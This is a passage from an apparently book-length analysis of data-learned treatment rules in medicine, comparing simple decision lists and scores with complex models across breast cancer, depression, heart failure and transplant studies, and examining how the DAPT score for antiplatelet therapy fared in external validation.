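Most evidence on whether doctors follow written rules concerns guidelines, which have far more authority than a rule learned from one trial. *Breast cancer treatment in clinical practice compared to best evidence* (2004) compared 464 women's treatment with American cancer guidelines and with the best regimens from pooled trials. Only 45.0% of the women received treatment that matched either. Surgeons removed the whole breast too often, and doctors gave too little radiation and combination chemotherapy. The odds of getting tamoxifen rose by 4% with each year of age, although the researchers did not consider this association clinically significant.

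Doctors may have good reason to depart from a guideline, such as when a woman refuses chemotherapy or is too frail for it. The study counted departures but did not show how many were justified or how they affected the women's outcomes. Still, given these departures, doctors are unlikely to apply a decision list to every eligible patient merely because they can read it.

Explanations can increase trust without improving judgement. Lage and colleagues describe a 2015 study of clinical decision support by Bussone and others, in which overly detailed explanations increased users' trust but led them to rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented the over-reliance but reduced trust. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), also set in clinical decision support, timed people as they assessed cases with an AI system's advice. They took 36.0 seconds per case without an explanation and 43.1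 seconds with the fullest kind. They spent no more time when the explanation was wrong, which suggests that the error did not prompt them to look more carefully. The explanations were of a complex model's advice, so the result may not apply to a rule that clinicians can work through themselves.

The apartment experiments also measured whether people improved on the model by adjusting its predictions. For ordinary apartments, participants with a model made better estimates than those without one, but would have done even better by copying its predictions. For an unusual apartment that the model overpriced, participants who had never seen the model came closest to the real price.

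For treatment rules, this suggests examining the reason for an override. An oncologist in 1985 who gave the 48-year-old tamoxifen because her tumour was ER-positive would have been right. The rule left out ER status, which the pooled trials later confirmed is an effect modifier. An allergy, a drug interaction or a firm preference is also a good reason to override the rule, because the rule didn't take it into account.

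Overrides based on prognosis are harder to defend. A doctor might add tamoxifen because a woman has many affected lymph nodes and "needs everything". Her high risk is a reason to treat only if the drug works for her, which is unlikely if her tumour is ER-poor. Overriding a rule because age "should count for more" is even harder to defend, since the rule was learned from the ages and outcomes of all the patients in the trial. The exception is when the rule is so unstable that a slightly different sample would have produced different cutoffs.

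Doctors cannot easily learn from experience which of their overrides help. Participants in the apartment experiments saw the real prices during training, but a doctor sees each patient's outcome under only one treatment. A patient who recovers after an override might also have recovered on the treatment the rule recommended.

Analysts could use data from a completed randomised trial to estimate a rule's value with and without clinicians' overrides. Clinicians would first read the patients' records, without knowing their treatments or outcomes, and mark the recommendations they would override. Suppose that a trial assigned 1,000 patients to a drug or a control treatment with equal chances, and that clinicians would withhold the drug from 100 patients for whom the rule recommends it. Of these 100 patients, 50 received the drug in the trial and 30 of them recovered, compared with 25 of the 50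 who received the control. The overrides would therefore have led to 10 fewer recoveries among these 100 patients, or 1 fewer per 100 across the whole trial.

The standard error of that 10-point difference is also about 10 points, so the overrides could easily have been harmless or helpful. Clinicians reading records would also miss much of what they notice in a consultation. It is more practical to record the reason for each override. If many doctors cite the same characteristic, and the original trial recorded it, analysts can test whether it modifies the treatment effect using all 1,000 patients instead of 100.

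## What simplicity costs in patient outcomes

A short rule can lead to worse patient outcomes than a more complex model because it leaves out characteristics, or combinations of them, that the model would use. This loss is hard to measure, partly because many comparisons of simple and complex models measure how well they predict outcomes rather than how patients do under the treatments they recommend.

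### Predicting well and choosing well

Analysts can judge a model by how accurately it predicts outcomes, how accurately it estimates treatment effects, or the value of the policy they derive from it. In a hypothetical trial, half the patients have mild disease and half have severe disease, and half of each group are young. Without the drug, 75% of mild cases and 25% of severe cases recover. The drug raises the recovery rate by 5 percentage points for young patients and 15 for older ones.

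| What the model uses | Average error in predicted recovery, points | Average error in estimated effect, points | Recovery under its policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment only | 25 | 5 | 60% |
| Treatment and severity | 2.5 | 5 | 60% |
| Treatment, severity and how the effect varies with age | 0 | 0 | 60% |

Adding severity to the model removes nine tenths of the prediction error but does not improve the estimated effects. Adding age makes those estimates exact. Neither addition changes anyone's treatment, because the drug helps every group and all three models lead to treating everyone. If a treatment has no drawbacks, the decision depends only on the sign of its effect. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) concludes more generally that good treatment decisions do not require accurate effect estimates.

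A more accurate model can lead to a worse policy. *Performance guarantees for individualized treatment rules* (Qian and Murphy, 2011) gives an example with one characteristic, *x*, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The average outcome is (*x* − 1/3)² on treatment A and −(*x* − 1/3)² on treatment B, so nobody does better on B.

| Model of the effect | Mean squared error, beyond unavoidable noise | Policy | Value |
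|---|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | 0.237 | A for everyone | 0.444 |
| Changes with *x* along a straight line | 0.089 | A if *x* is below 2/3, otherwise B | 0.358 |

The sloping line fits much better, but it crosses zero at 2/3 and so gives one patient in six the wrong treatment.

Qian and Murphy also prove that a good enough prediction model guarantees a good policy. If every patient had at least a 1/*S* chance of getting each treatment, then

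value lost ≤ 2 × √*S* × √(excess prediction error)

where the excess is the mean squared error beyond the noise that no model could remove. In a trial with 1:1 randomisation, *S* is 2. To guarantee a loss of no more than 1 percentage point of recovery, the predicted chances of recovery would have to be within about 0.35 points of the truth for a typical patient. Few trials could achieve that. The guarantee also works in only one direction, since the cruder model in the table has the larger error and loses nothing.

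The same gap between prediction and choice appears in real patients. Santana, Katayama and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF*, analysed four trials in a form of heart failure in which the heart pumps out a normal share of its blood. The largest, TOPCAT, compared the drug spironolactone with placebo. They trained a model on only the patients who took spironolactone, to predict who would improve by a meaningful amount. Given a patient who improved and one who did not, the model ranks the one who improved higher 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

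The model relied mainly on how bad patients' symptoms were at the start, and patients with worse symptoms have more room to improve, whatever they are given. It ranked patients about as well in the placebo arm. Santana and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect of spironolactone between predicted responders and non-responders (p = 0.17), though many papers would call the first group "responders" to the drug.

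### Lists against regression in simulated trials

Only in simulations do analysts know a policy's true value. Zhang and colleagues compared their decision lists with linear regression and with a flexible black-box model, support vector regression. The regression policy is itself a linear score, but a long one. Each method learned from 500 simulated patients if there were two treatments and from 750 if there were three. These are the average values over 1,000 repetitions when patients had 10 characteristics and a higher outcome was better:

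| What determines the best treatment | Treatments | List | Regression | Black box | Characteristics used, list / regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decision list | 2 | 2.78 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 1.6 / 9.0 |
| A linear rule, two characteristics | 2 | 2.70 | 2.80 | 2.79 | 1.6 / 9.0 |
| A curved boundary | 2 | 2.59 | 2.54 | 2.53 | 1.7 / 9.1 |
| A linear rule, four characteristics | 2 | 2.89 | 3.37 | 3.35 | 2.5 / 9.5 |
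| A decision list | 3 | 2.90 | 2.67 | 2.59 | 1.9 / 9.5 |
| A curved boundary | 3 | 3.98 | 3.46 | 3.95 | 1.6 / 9.2 |
| A linear rule, four characteristics | 3 | 3.22 | 3.75 | 3.73 | 2.6 / 9.7 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the lists as competitive throughout, but the lists' share of the possible gain over giving everyone the same treatment varies between rows. In the fourth row, giving everyone the same treatment has a value of 2.00, and the formula behind the simulation implies that the best possible policy has a value of about 3.37. The regression achieves all of that gain and the list only about two thirds. In the first row, the best single treatment has a value of about 2.20 and the best possible policy about 2.80. The list achieves nearly all of that gain and the regression little more than half.

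Decision lists do worst compared with regression when several characteristics each add a little to the benefit, because a list that uses only two or three of them ignores the rest. With a yes-or-no outcome and two treatments, when the best rule was a linear combination of four characteristics, treatment succeeded in 71% of patients with the list and 76% with the regression. When the best rule was itself a list, the success rates were 77% with the list and 74% with the regression.

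The black box did not have the highest value in any row, even where the boundary was curved. Irrelevant characteristics also reduced its value the most. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of characteristics from 10 to 50, its value in the sixth row fell from 3.95 to 3.47, while the list's fell only from 3.98 to 3.95. A flexible model can represent almost any pattern, but the right one is hard to estimate from a few hundred noisy outcomes.

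The regression may still have contained useful information even though it performed worse than a list, because the lists' doubly robust scores used predictions from the same kind of regression. The list method added a direct search for the policy with the highest value.

### One survivor in a hundred, and one point of depression

For the NSABP breast cancer trial, Zhang and colleagues compared their list with a logistic regression that adds tamoxifen if

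0.274 × log(1 + affected nodes) + 0.116 × log(1 + ER) + 0.076 × log(1 + PR) + 0.024 × tumour size + 0.021 × age > 1.674

and otherwise recommends chemotherapy alone. In cross-validation, estimated three-year disease-free survival was 0.65 under the list and 0.66 under the regression. The two policies gave 86% of the women the same treatment. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the list is much easier to interpret and preserves quality.

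The trial was too small to show whether using the list lowers survival. The comparison depends only on the women for whom the two policies recommend different treatments, about 163 of the 1,164 (14%). With half of them in each arm, the difference in survival between the arms has a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points in this group, or about 1 point across the whole trial. Using the list could therefore make no difference to survival, or it could mean that 3 fewer women in every 100 survive. Detecting a true difference of 1 point with 80% power would take about 10,000 women.

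The longer rule uses the oestrogen receptor (ER), which the list ignores, and favours tamoxifen more strongly for women with affected lymph nodes. The pooled tamoxifen trials later supported both choices, but cross-validation showed little benefit from either. Zhang and colleagues give no estimate for adding tamoxifen for every woman, so their comparison does not show whether either policy improves on doing that.

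The gap was wider in the depression trial. The estimated score on the Hamilton depression scale, where lower is better, was 12.9 under the four-characteristic list and 11.8 under a regression that used 24 characteristics. Zhang and colleagues again describe the list as high in quality. *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (2012), which analyses the same trial, takes a change of 4 points as clinically meaningful. An average loss of 1.1 points could still include losses of that size, because the choice of policy affects only the patients whom the two policies would treat differently. For example, the average loss would be 1.1 points if 27% of patients each did worse by 4 points and the rest were unaffected.

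Another yardstick comes from *Augmented Outcome-weighted Learning for Optimal Treatment Regimes* (2017), which applied several methods to the same 647 patients. Each policy could choose between only two of the three treatments. These are the cross-validated depression scores for five of the methods:

| Method | Nefazodone or psychotherapy | Nefazodone or combination | Psychotherapy or combination |
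|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised regression | 16.30 | 11.20 | 10.95 |
| Random forest | 16.27 | 11.05 | 10.93 |
| Classification tree | 16.45 | 10.97 | 10.96 |
| Linear score, residual weighted learning | 15.45 | 11.09 | 10.88 |
| Curved boundary, residual weighted learning | 16.29 | 11.33 | 11.07 |

Added complexity did not improve outcomes here. When the combination was available, the random forest, which averages many trees, did no better than a single tree. A linear score was the best policy for choosing between the two single treatments. Access to the combination mattered more, making a difference of about 5 points. The list's shortfall of 1.1 points is more than a fifth of that.

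A worse problem for the list is that giving every patient the combination may well beat it. In the table, every policy that could use the combination scored about 11, roughly 2 points better than the list, though the comparison is rough because the estimates come from different cross-validation procedures. Qian and Murphy's own rule for this trial gave every patient the combination.

Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, tested whether choosing treatments individually beats giving everyone the best single treatment. They used part of the data to learn both a policy and the best single treatment, compared the two on other patients, and averaged the results over many random splits of the data. In the depression trial, they found no significant evidence that choosing individually was better. In 8% of the splits, an analysis of that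 split alone would have found a significant benefit, but Li and Brunskill think those findings are probably false.

A non-significant result from 647 patients in three arms does not rule out a useful policy, but it changes what the 1.1-point gap means. The list was supposed to spare some patients the burden of two treatments, and a clinic could reasonably accept slightly worse symptoms for that. But if nobody has shown that the regression improves on giving everyone the combination, then symptoms under the list are best compared with symptoms under the combination also, and that gap is probably larger than 1.1 points.

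### Imitating a black box

To build a surrogate rule, analysts fit a flexible model to the trial, use it to predict each patient's treatment effect, and then fit a short, readable tree to those predictions as if they were data. Logan, Sparapani and colleagues (2017) call this "fit the fit" in *Decision making and uncertainty quantification for individualized treatments*.

Their flexible model was BART (Bayesian additive regression trees), which adds up the predictions of many small trees, typically 200. They applied it to registry data on 3,802 people who received fludarabine with either melphalan or busulfan before a transplant of blood-forming cells.

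| Strategy | Estimated one-year survival |
|---|---|
| Busulfan for everyone | 65.1% |
| Melphalan for everyone | 66.7% |
| BART's recommendations | 67.7% |
| Tree fitted to BART's predictions | 67.7% |
| A policy based on perfect knowledge of the effects | 68.2% |

Logan and colleagues added characteristics to the tree one at a time until its fit to BART's predictions improved by less than 1%. The final tree accounted for 97% of the variation in predicted effects. The first split, on whether the patient had non-Hodgkin lymphoma, was enough to reproduce all of BART's recommendations. Patients with lymphoma did about 5 points better on busulfan, and everyone else did about 3 points better on melphalan. The later splits only refined the estimated size of the benefit. For example, melphalan's advantage was about 5 points in acute myeloid leukaemia and 1 point in the remaining diseases. A clinician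 might want those numbers when discussing side effects, but the later splits don't improve survival because they don't change which drug is recommended.

In this case the simple policy's estimated survival was no worse than BART's. The evidence that BART itself was right is weaker, because doctors had chosen the treatments and the survival estimates in the table come from BART's own predictions. The advantage over giving everyone melphalan was also just 1 point, because only about a fifth of the patients were recommended busulfan.

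Shen, Geleijnse and Kaptein (2023), in *Making Accurate and Interpretable Treatment Decisions for Binary Outcomes*, compared simple models trained to imitate BART with simple models fitted directly to patients' outcomes. In simulations, imitation produced better rules for both depth-two trees and logistic regression, and the rules varied less from one sample to the next. This is probably because BART's predictions are smoother than the raw binary outcomes.

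The direct method in that comparison was weak, however. It fitted a tree to predict outcomes, and a depth-two tree may use all its splits on prognostic factors and leave none for treatment. A policy tree, which searches for the highest estimated value, would avoid this problem, but Shen and colleagues did not test one. Hatamyar and Kreif compared imitation with a policy tree in simulations of rare outcomes, and imitation again performed better.

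Shen and colleagues also applied their method to chemotherapy after surgery in 27,057 Dutch patients with colon cancer. They repeated the analysis with different weights for the burden of chemotherapy, each a fraction of the harm of dying within five years.

| Weight of the burden | BART, survival / total loss | Depth-two tree, survival / total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69.5% / 0.305 | 69.5% / 0.305 |
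| 5% | 69.4% / 0.334 | 69.5% / 0.334 |
| 10% | 68.8% / 0.360 | 68.9% / 0.362 |
| 15% | 65.5% / 0.379 | 67.6% / 0.385 |

The total loss adds the burden of treatment to the chance of death. In the last row, the tree has better survival but a worse loss, which is possible only if it treats more people. Judging by the figures, the tree gives chemotherapy to about 41% of patients and BART to about 23%. The losses alone, 0.379 and 0.385, make the two policies look nearly the same. As in the transplant study, BART was also used to evaluate both policies, and the patients were not randomised.

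### What a faithful copy can still get wrong

A surrogate tree and a policy tree can have the same shape and use the same data, but they are fitted to different criteria. Fitting a surrogate to predicted effects favours splits that separate large benefits from small ones, even if both groups should get the drug. The surrogate can therefore make the same mistake as the causal tree in the earlier example, which split on blood pressure when a gene variant was the better guide to treatment. Shen and colleagues avoid this by fitting the tree to BART's recommendations. Their method gives less weight to uncertain recommendations, but it does not account for how much worse a patient would do under the wrong one.

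A surrogate also inherits its model's errors, as the 2016 decision lists do, and copying the model can add more. The heart failure trials show how much value can be lost this way. Santana and colleagues first removed the part of each patient's outcome that prognostic factors explained. They used the remainder to estimate how each characteristic changed the drug's effect, then fitted a depth-three tree to the predicted effects.

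| Drug (patients) | Variation in predicted effects the tree explains | Agreement on who is in the higher-benefit group | First question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone (1,536) | 67% | 79% | Diabetes |
| Isosorbide mononitrate (215) | 64% | 82% | Insulin use |
| Inorganic nitrite (196) | 59% | 78% | Blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function |
| Sildenafil (191) | 54% | 81% | Oedema in the text, diabetes in the figure caption |

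Santana and colleagues call the trees usable at the bedside but do not estimate any tree's value. Each tree puts about one patient in five in a different group from the model it imitates.

The spironolactone results allow a rough calculation. On a 100-point questionnaire about symptoms and quality of life, the half of patients with higher predicted benefit did 2.4 points better on the drug than on placebo, while the other half did 4.8 points worse. Suppose the tree also selects half of the patients, and that those it misplaces are typical of their groups.

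| Policy | Average gain over placebo for everyone |
|---|---|
| Spironolactone for everyone | −1.2 points |
| Spironolactone for the half the full model selects | +1.2 points |
| Spironolactone for the half the tree selects | +0.4 points |

A tree that agrees with the model for 79% of patients could therefore lose almost two thirds of its value. The loss would be smaller if the misplaced patients were mostly close to the dividing line, where the choice of treatment matters less. We cannot tell which is the case from the percentage of agreement alone.

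The 7.2-point difference between the two halves is the paper's most striking result, but a policy based on it gains only 1.2 points, and the usual threshold for a meaningful change on this questionnaire is 5 points. Even 1.2 may be too high, because the model learned the groups from the trial's outcomes. Santana and colleagues tested the difference by shuffling the treatment assignments while keeping patients in the same groups, which does not account for this.

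Santana and colleagues also applied each model to the other three trials. The models for spironolactone, isosorbide mononitrate and inorganic nitrite each gave a significant result in its own trial, but only the inorganic nitrite model did so in another. They take this as strong evidence that the models identify drug-specific effects, though they acknowledge in their methods section that overfitting would produce the same pattern.

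### A different simple rule for every patient

In *Locally Interpretable Individualized Treatment Rules for Black-Box Decision Models*, Khadem Charvadeh, Panageas and Chen (2026) argue against looking for one simple rule for all patients. They say a global rule is still "one-size-fits-all" even when its recommendations differ between patients. They cite a study of CYP2D6, a gene that affects how the body converts tamoxifen into its active form. Among women taking tamoxifen, both those who converted it poorly and those who converted it very fast were more likely to die of breast cancer than women in between, a U-shaped pattern that a linear rule cannot represent.

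The method first trains a neural network to predict outcomes. For each patient, it then generates many artificial patients with similar characteristics and fits several linear formulas to the network's predictions for them. A second network selects the formula that applies to the patient, and the doctor sees that formula with a weight for each characteristic.

In simulations with 2,000 to 40,000 patients, this method recommended the best treatment for more than 99% of patients, compared with about 83% for a single linear rule. But the simulated patients fell into four regions, divided at the medians of two characteristics, with a different linear rule in each, so a single linear rule was bound to do badly. Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues did not test a tree with a linear score at the end of each branch. Such a tree could represent that pattern exactly, and a clinician could read it in full.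 A tree with two cutoffs, or a score with a squared term, could also handle the U shape in the tamoxifen example.

They then applied the method to 1,819 women starting hormone therapy for breast cancer, who took either tamoxifen or an aromatase inhibitor, a drug that lowers oestrogen production. The aim was to limit any rise in AST, a blood marker of liver damage. The neural network explained 91% of the variation in the change in AST among test patients, and a linear model explained 78%. Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues conclude that treatment choice here needs a flexible model. The estimated values do not support that:

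| Policy | Women given an aromatase inhibitor, of 454 | Average change in AST (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 85 | −2.196 |
| Outcome weighted learning, linear score | 41 | −2.403 |
| Tamoxifen for everyone (recommended by a causal forest) | 0 | −2.733 |
| Neural network | 30 | −2.800 |
| Local formulas | 28 | −2.922 |

Compared with giving every woman tamoxifen, the neural network improved the outcome by 0.07 units and the local formulas by 0.19. Both gains are small relative to the standard deviation of the change in AST, which was 22.6 units across all the women, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The local formulas' advantage comes entirely from the 28 women to whom they would give an aromatase inhibitor. They also did better than the network they imitate, which is more likely due to chance than to a better policy. The two single linear rules looked worse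 than tamoxifen for everyone, which is evidence against them, but tamoxifen for everyone requires no model and did nearly as well as the most complex policy. Treatment was not randomised, and a liver marker is only one consideration in choosing a cancer drug.

The local formulas also lack much of what makes a simple rule useful. A doctor can work through one patient's formula but not how the neural network chose it. For two patients compared in the paper, higher creatinine, a marker of kidney function, pushes the recommendation in opposite directions, and for one of them race and marital status have large weights. A committee could not review such a policy before a clinic adopted it, because each patient would have a new formula.

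### The argument over interpretability

Cynthia Rudin, who co-developed the asthma decision list, made the best-known case for simple models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that an explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong about it, because an explanation that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. The transplant tree's single question reproduces all of BART's recommendations, so a clinic can use the question without BART. The heart failure trees do not always match their model, so a doctor reading a tree would see a different policy from the one the computer followed. In both cases it is sensible to treat the tree as the policy and estimate its value.

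Rudin also disputed that accuracy usually requires complexity, at least for data with meaningful characteristics such as age or a blood test result. She reasoned that if many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Her argument concerned prediction, but trials are noisy and treatment effects are usually small, so even more treatment policies should score about equally well. In the depression trial, trees, linear scores and forests all scored about the same when the combination was available, which fits this argument well.

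Policies that look nearly equal in a small trial may still differ in outcomes. The breast cancer trial, for example, could not have detected a loss of 1 or 2 survivors per 100. Near-equal policies may also treat individuals differently, as the decision list and the regression did for 14% of the women. And there may be no adequate simple model in the form that analysts prefer. In the simulations with four additive characteristics, the decision list fell short however many policies were nearly equal, although a four-item linear score would have worked.

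In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued that current methods cannot reliably explain a complex model's individual decisions, and that doctors and regulators should rely on rigorous validation instead. Medicine already relies on validation for drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. On this view, a black-box model that improves patient outcomes in a trial deserves more trust than an untested readable rule.

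This is a strong argument against relying on explanations for reassurance, and the experiments in which people failed to catch a transparent model's errors support it. Readability is still useful, though. Validation shows how a policy performs in the patients who took part, and held-out women from the NSABP trial would have had the same overlap between the two hormone receptors as the women whose data produced the rule. But an oncologist who knew how tamoxifen works could question the rule without new data. Readability did not ensure that anyone got the rule right, since the 1985 rule was wrong even though everyone could read it.

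Recent clinical comparisons make the choice between simple and complex policies look less urgent than either side supposed. Learned policies showed little or no clear advantage over the best single treatment in the septic shock study, the two antidepressant trials that Bian and colleagues combined, the chronic depression trial and the hormone therapy study. Where a complex policy has not beaten that treatment, a hospital gives up no proven benefit by choosing a simple rule, but it has no proven reason to adopt the simple rule either.

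## How learned rules fare in new patients: the DAPT score and others

Held-out patients come from the same trial as the patients used to learn the rule, but doctors use the rule in other hospitals, years later, often with newer drugs and devices. Researchers have rarely tested learned rules under those conditions. One exception is the DAPT score, the points score for drug treatment after a coronary stent, which they have tested many times.

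### The decision at one year

A stent is a small mesh tube that holds a narrowed heart artery open. Doctors insert it through a blood vessel, in a procedure called percutaneous coronary intervention. Blood can clot on the stent, so patients then take two drugs that stop platelets from clumping, aspirin and a second drug such as clopidogrel. This dual antiplatelet therapy (DAPT) prevents clots and heart attacks but causes bleeding. Patients who reach one year without a clot, heart attack or bleeding can stop the second drug or continue it.

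The DAPT Study, which ran in 11 countries from 2009 to 2014, tested that choice. Patients took both drugs for 12 months. Investigators then randomly assigned 11,648 of them to continue the second drug or take a placebo for 18 more months, while everyone stayed on aspirin. The investigators randomised only patients who had taken their tablets and had gone the first year without a heart attack, a stroke, a clotted stent, a repeat procedure or serious bleeding.

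Longer treatment reduced ischaemic events (heart attacks and clotted stents) from 3.9% to 2.1% but raised moderate or severe bleeding from 1.4% to 2.3%. If a bleed counts as much as an ischaemic event, giving everyone the longer treatment prevents about 0.9 more events per 100 patients than it causes.

### From two risk models to a points score

Robert Yeh, a cardiologist in Boston, and colleagues built the score from this trial in three steps.

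1. They considered 37 patient characteristics and fitted two risk models, one for ischaemic events and one for bleeding.
2. They used the models to predict each patient's two risks with and without the second drug. The predicted fall in ischaemic events minus the predicted rise in bleeding was the patient's predicted net benefit.
3. They fitted a linear regression to these predictions, kept the characteristics that explained more than 1% of the variation, and gave each a small whole number of points.

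The score is therefore a surrogate rule for the two risk models. The developers also looked for characteristics that changed the drug's relative effect, but none stayed in the final models. The models assume that continuing multiplies every patient's rate of ischaemic events by 0.52 and rate of bleeding by 1.66. When both risks are low,

net benefit ≈ 0.48 × ischaemic risk − 0.66 × bleeding risk

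Continuing the drug is then worthwhile if a patient's ischaemic risk without it is more than about 1.4 times their bleeding risk. This is the earlier argument for using a risk score as a treatment policy, applied to two risks at once.

The developers left high blood pressure, kidney disease and narrowed leg arteries out of the DAPT score because these conditions raised the risks of both bleeding and heart attack, and so were little help in predicting the balance between the two. A patient with all three conditions can have the same score as a patient with none, despite being more likely both to bleed and to have a heart attack.

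The table scores two invented patients.

| Characteristic | Points | Man aged 58 | Woman aged 77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age under 65 / 65–74 / 75 or over | 0 / −1 / −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Smoked in the past year | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heart attack led to this stent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier heart attack or coronary procedure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stent narrower than 3 mm | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stent coated with paclitaxel | 1 | 0 | 0 |
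| Heart failure or very weak pumping | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stent in a vein graft | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −2 to 10 | 3 | 1 |

The rule is to continue the second drug at 2 points or more, so the man continues and the woman stops. At 74 she would have had 2 points and continued. *The evolution of dual antiplatelet therapy in patients with coronary artery disease* points out that age is the only item that reflects bleeding risk. An earlier serious bleed does not change the total, because the trial's data did not include earlier bleeding.

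### Results in the trial that produced the score

The developers compared continuing with placebo on each side of the cutoff.

| Outcome over 18 months | 2 or more (5,917 patients): continued / placebo | Difference, points | Below 2 (5,731 patients): continued / placebo | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic events | 2.7% / 5.7% | −3.0 | 1.7% / 2.3% | −0.7 |
| Moderate or severe bleeding | 1.8% / 1.4% | +0.4 | 3.0% / 1.4% | +1.5 |
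| Death | 2.1% / 2.1% | 0.0 | 1.7% / 0.9% | +0.7 |

(Some differences do not match the rounded percentages exactly.) The contrast between the groups was statistically significant for ischaemic events (p < 0.001) and bleeding (p = 0.02), but not for death (p = 0.14).

If the two kinds of event count equally, continuing treatment prevents a net 2.6 events per 100 patients with high scores and causes a net 0.8 per 100 patients with low scores. About half of the patients had high scores, so following the score prevents a net 1.3 events per 100 patients compared with stopping for everyone. Continuing for everyone prevents 0.9. The score's advantage over the best single treatment is therefore about 0.4 events per 100 patients, even in the data used to develop it.

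That advantage depends on how bad a bleed is compared with an ischaemic event. If a bleed counts less than about half as much, patients with low scores also gain from continuing, and the best policy is to continue for everyone. But low-scoring patients who continued had a higher death rate, which is a reason to be cautious about that policy.

The developers chose the cutoff after seeing the results. They divided the patients into approximate quarters by score, compared the treatments in each quarter, and then set the cutoff at 2, which was also the median score.

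| Score | Patients | Ischaemic events prevented per 100 | Extra bleeds per 100 | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 0 | 2,729 | 0.7 | 2.0 | −1.2 |
| 1 | 3,002 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 3,011 | 2.6 | 0.7 | +1.9 |
| 3 to 10 | 2,906 | 3.4 | 0.0 | +3.4 |

The net gain increases most between scores of 1 and 2, where the cutoff falls, and some of that increase looks like chance. On placebo, patients with a score of 2 had more ischaemic events than patients with a score of 1 (4.3% and 2.7%), as expected. On the second drug, patients with a score of 2 had fewer (1.6% and 2.1%), which is hard to explain if the score measures risk.

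The developers' models also imply a smaller contrast. Patients with low scores had placebo rates of 2.3% for ischaemic events and 1.4% for bleeding. If the relative effects were the same for everyone, continuing would prevent 1.1 ischaemic events and cause 0.9 bleeds per 100 of these patients, a net benefit of only 0.2. The net loss of 0.8 observed in the trial has a standard error of about 0.5, so chance could account for all of it. The evidence for continuing at high scores is much stronger than the evidence for stopping at low ones.

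The developers resampled the patients to correct the models' discrimination for optimism, which lowered the estimates from 0.70 to 0.68 for ischaemic events and from 0.68 to 0.66 for bleeding. Discrimination is the chance that a model ranks a patient who had an event above one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The correction does not apply to the treatment effects on either side of the cutoff. The developers called their analysis exploratory and advised cautious use until others had tested the score.

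### Checks that could test only risk

The developers tested the score externally on 8,136 patients from PROTECT, a trial in 36 countries, who had no heart attack, clotted stent or serious bleed in the first year. PROTECT had randomly assigned the type of stent, not the length of drug treatment, and doctors probably kept some kinds of patient on both drugs for longer. The developers could therefore check whether patients with high scores had more events, but not whether they benefited more from continuing both drugs.

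Other researchers ran similar checks. The American College of Cardiology's *External Validation of DAPT Score* (2017) summarises a study of 12,223 patients from three Japanese studies. *DAPT Score and the Impact of Ticagrelor Monotherapy During the Second Year* (Chichareon, Modolo and colleagues, 2020) analyses 11,289 patients from GLOBAL LEADERS, a trial with newer stents. Follow-up ranged from one year to nearly two, so differences within a row are more informative than differences between rows.

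| Patients | Ischaemic events, high / low score | Serious bleeding, high / low score |
|---|---|---|
| DAPT Study, placebo arm | 5.7% / 2.3% | 1.4% / 1.4% |
| PROTECT | 1.5% / 0.7% | 0.4% / 0.5% |
| Japanese studies | 1.5% / 0.9% | 2.1% / 2.7% |
| GLOBAL LEADERS | 1.6% / 0.7% | 0.3% / 0.5% |

High scorers had significantly more ischaemic events in all three new groups. They also bled somewhat less, but the difference was not significant in any group. The score therefore ranks patients by ischaemic risk roughly correctly.

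A score can rank patients correctly and still have the wrong cutoff. High-scoring Japanese patients had more bleeds than ischaemic events, the reverse of the pattern in the DAPT Study. If the DAPT Study's relative effects applied, continuing the second drug would prevent about 0.7 ischaemic events per 100 of these patients and cause about 1.4 bleeds. If the two count equally, the rule would do more harm than good in the patients it selects for longer treatment. These estimates are rough because some of the patients were still taking the second drug and others had stopped. The College's commentary also calls for studies of the score's usefulness in practice, because ischaemic events were rare even at high scores.

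The DAPT score performed worst in the largest check. In *External Validation of the DAPT Score in a Nationwide Population*, Ueda, Jernberg and colleagues (2018) followed 41,101 Swedish patients who had completed a year of both drugs without an event. The score's discrimination was 0.58 for heart attacks and clotted stents and 0.49 for fatal or major bleeding. The risk of a heart attack or clotted stent rose significantly only at 3 points or more. Serious bleeding was about half as common as in the DAPT Study's placebo arm. Ueda and colleagues concluded that the score and its cutoff may not apply to ordinary patients.

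John Bittl, a cardiologist quoted by Foster (2018), called the result "a swing and a miss for the DAPT score". The score's developers, Yeh, Kereiakes and colleagues (2019), disagreed in a published reply titled *The DAPT Score in Sweden: Successful Validation, Flawed Interpretation*.

One objection to the Swedish analysis is that discrimination for each outcome is the wrong test. Chichareon and colleagues note that the score combines the two risks to separate patients in whom one outweighs the other. If everyone had the same bleeding risk, the score's discrimination for bleeding would be 0.5, but it could still identify who gains most from continuing. This is a fair defence of the score but not of the cutoff, because the balance between the two risks was different in Sweden, and patients there with exactly 2 points had no clear excess of heart attacks or clots.

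Neither side could settle the matter with a registry, because doctors had chosen how long each patient took the drugs.

### Older trials that randomised the duration

A trial that randomly assigned treatment length can test the score as a policy, even if nobody calculated the score at the time. *Use of the Dual-Antiplatelet Therapy Score to Guide Treatment Duration* (Piccolo, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2017) did this with PRODIGY, which had compared 24 months of both drugs with 6 months, by calculating scores for 1,970 patients from the trial's records.

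| Change with 24 months instead of 6, points | 2 or more (884 patients) | Below 2 (1,086 patients) | p for the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, heart attack or stroke | −2.05 (−5.04 to 0.95) | +2.91 (−0.43 to 6.25) | 0.030 |
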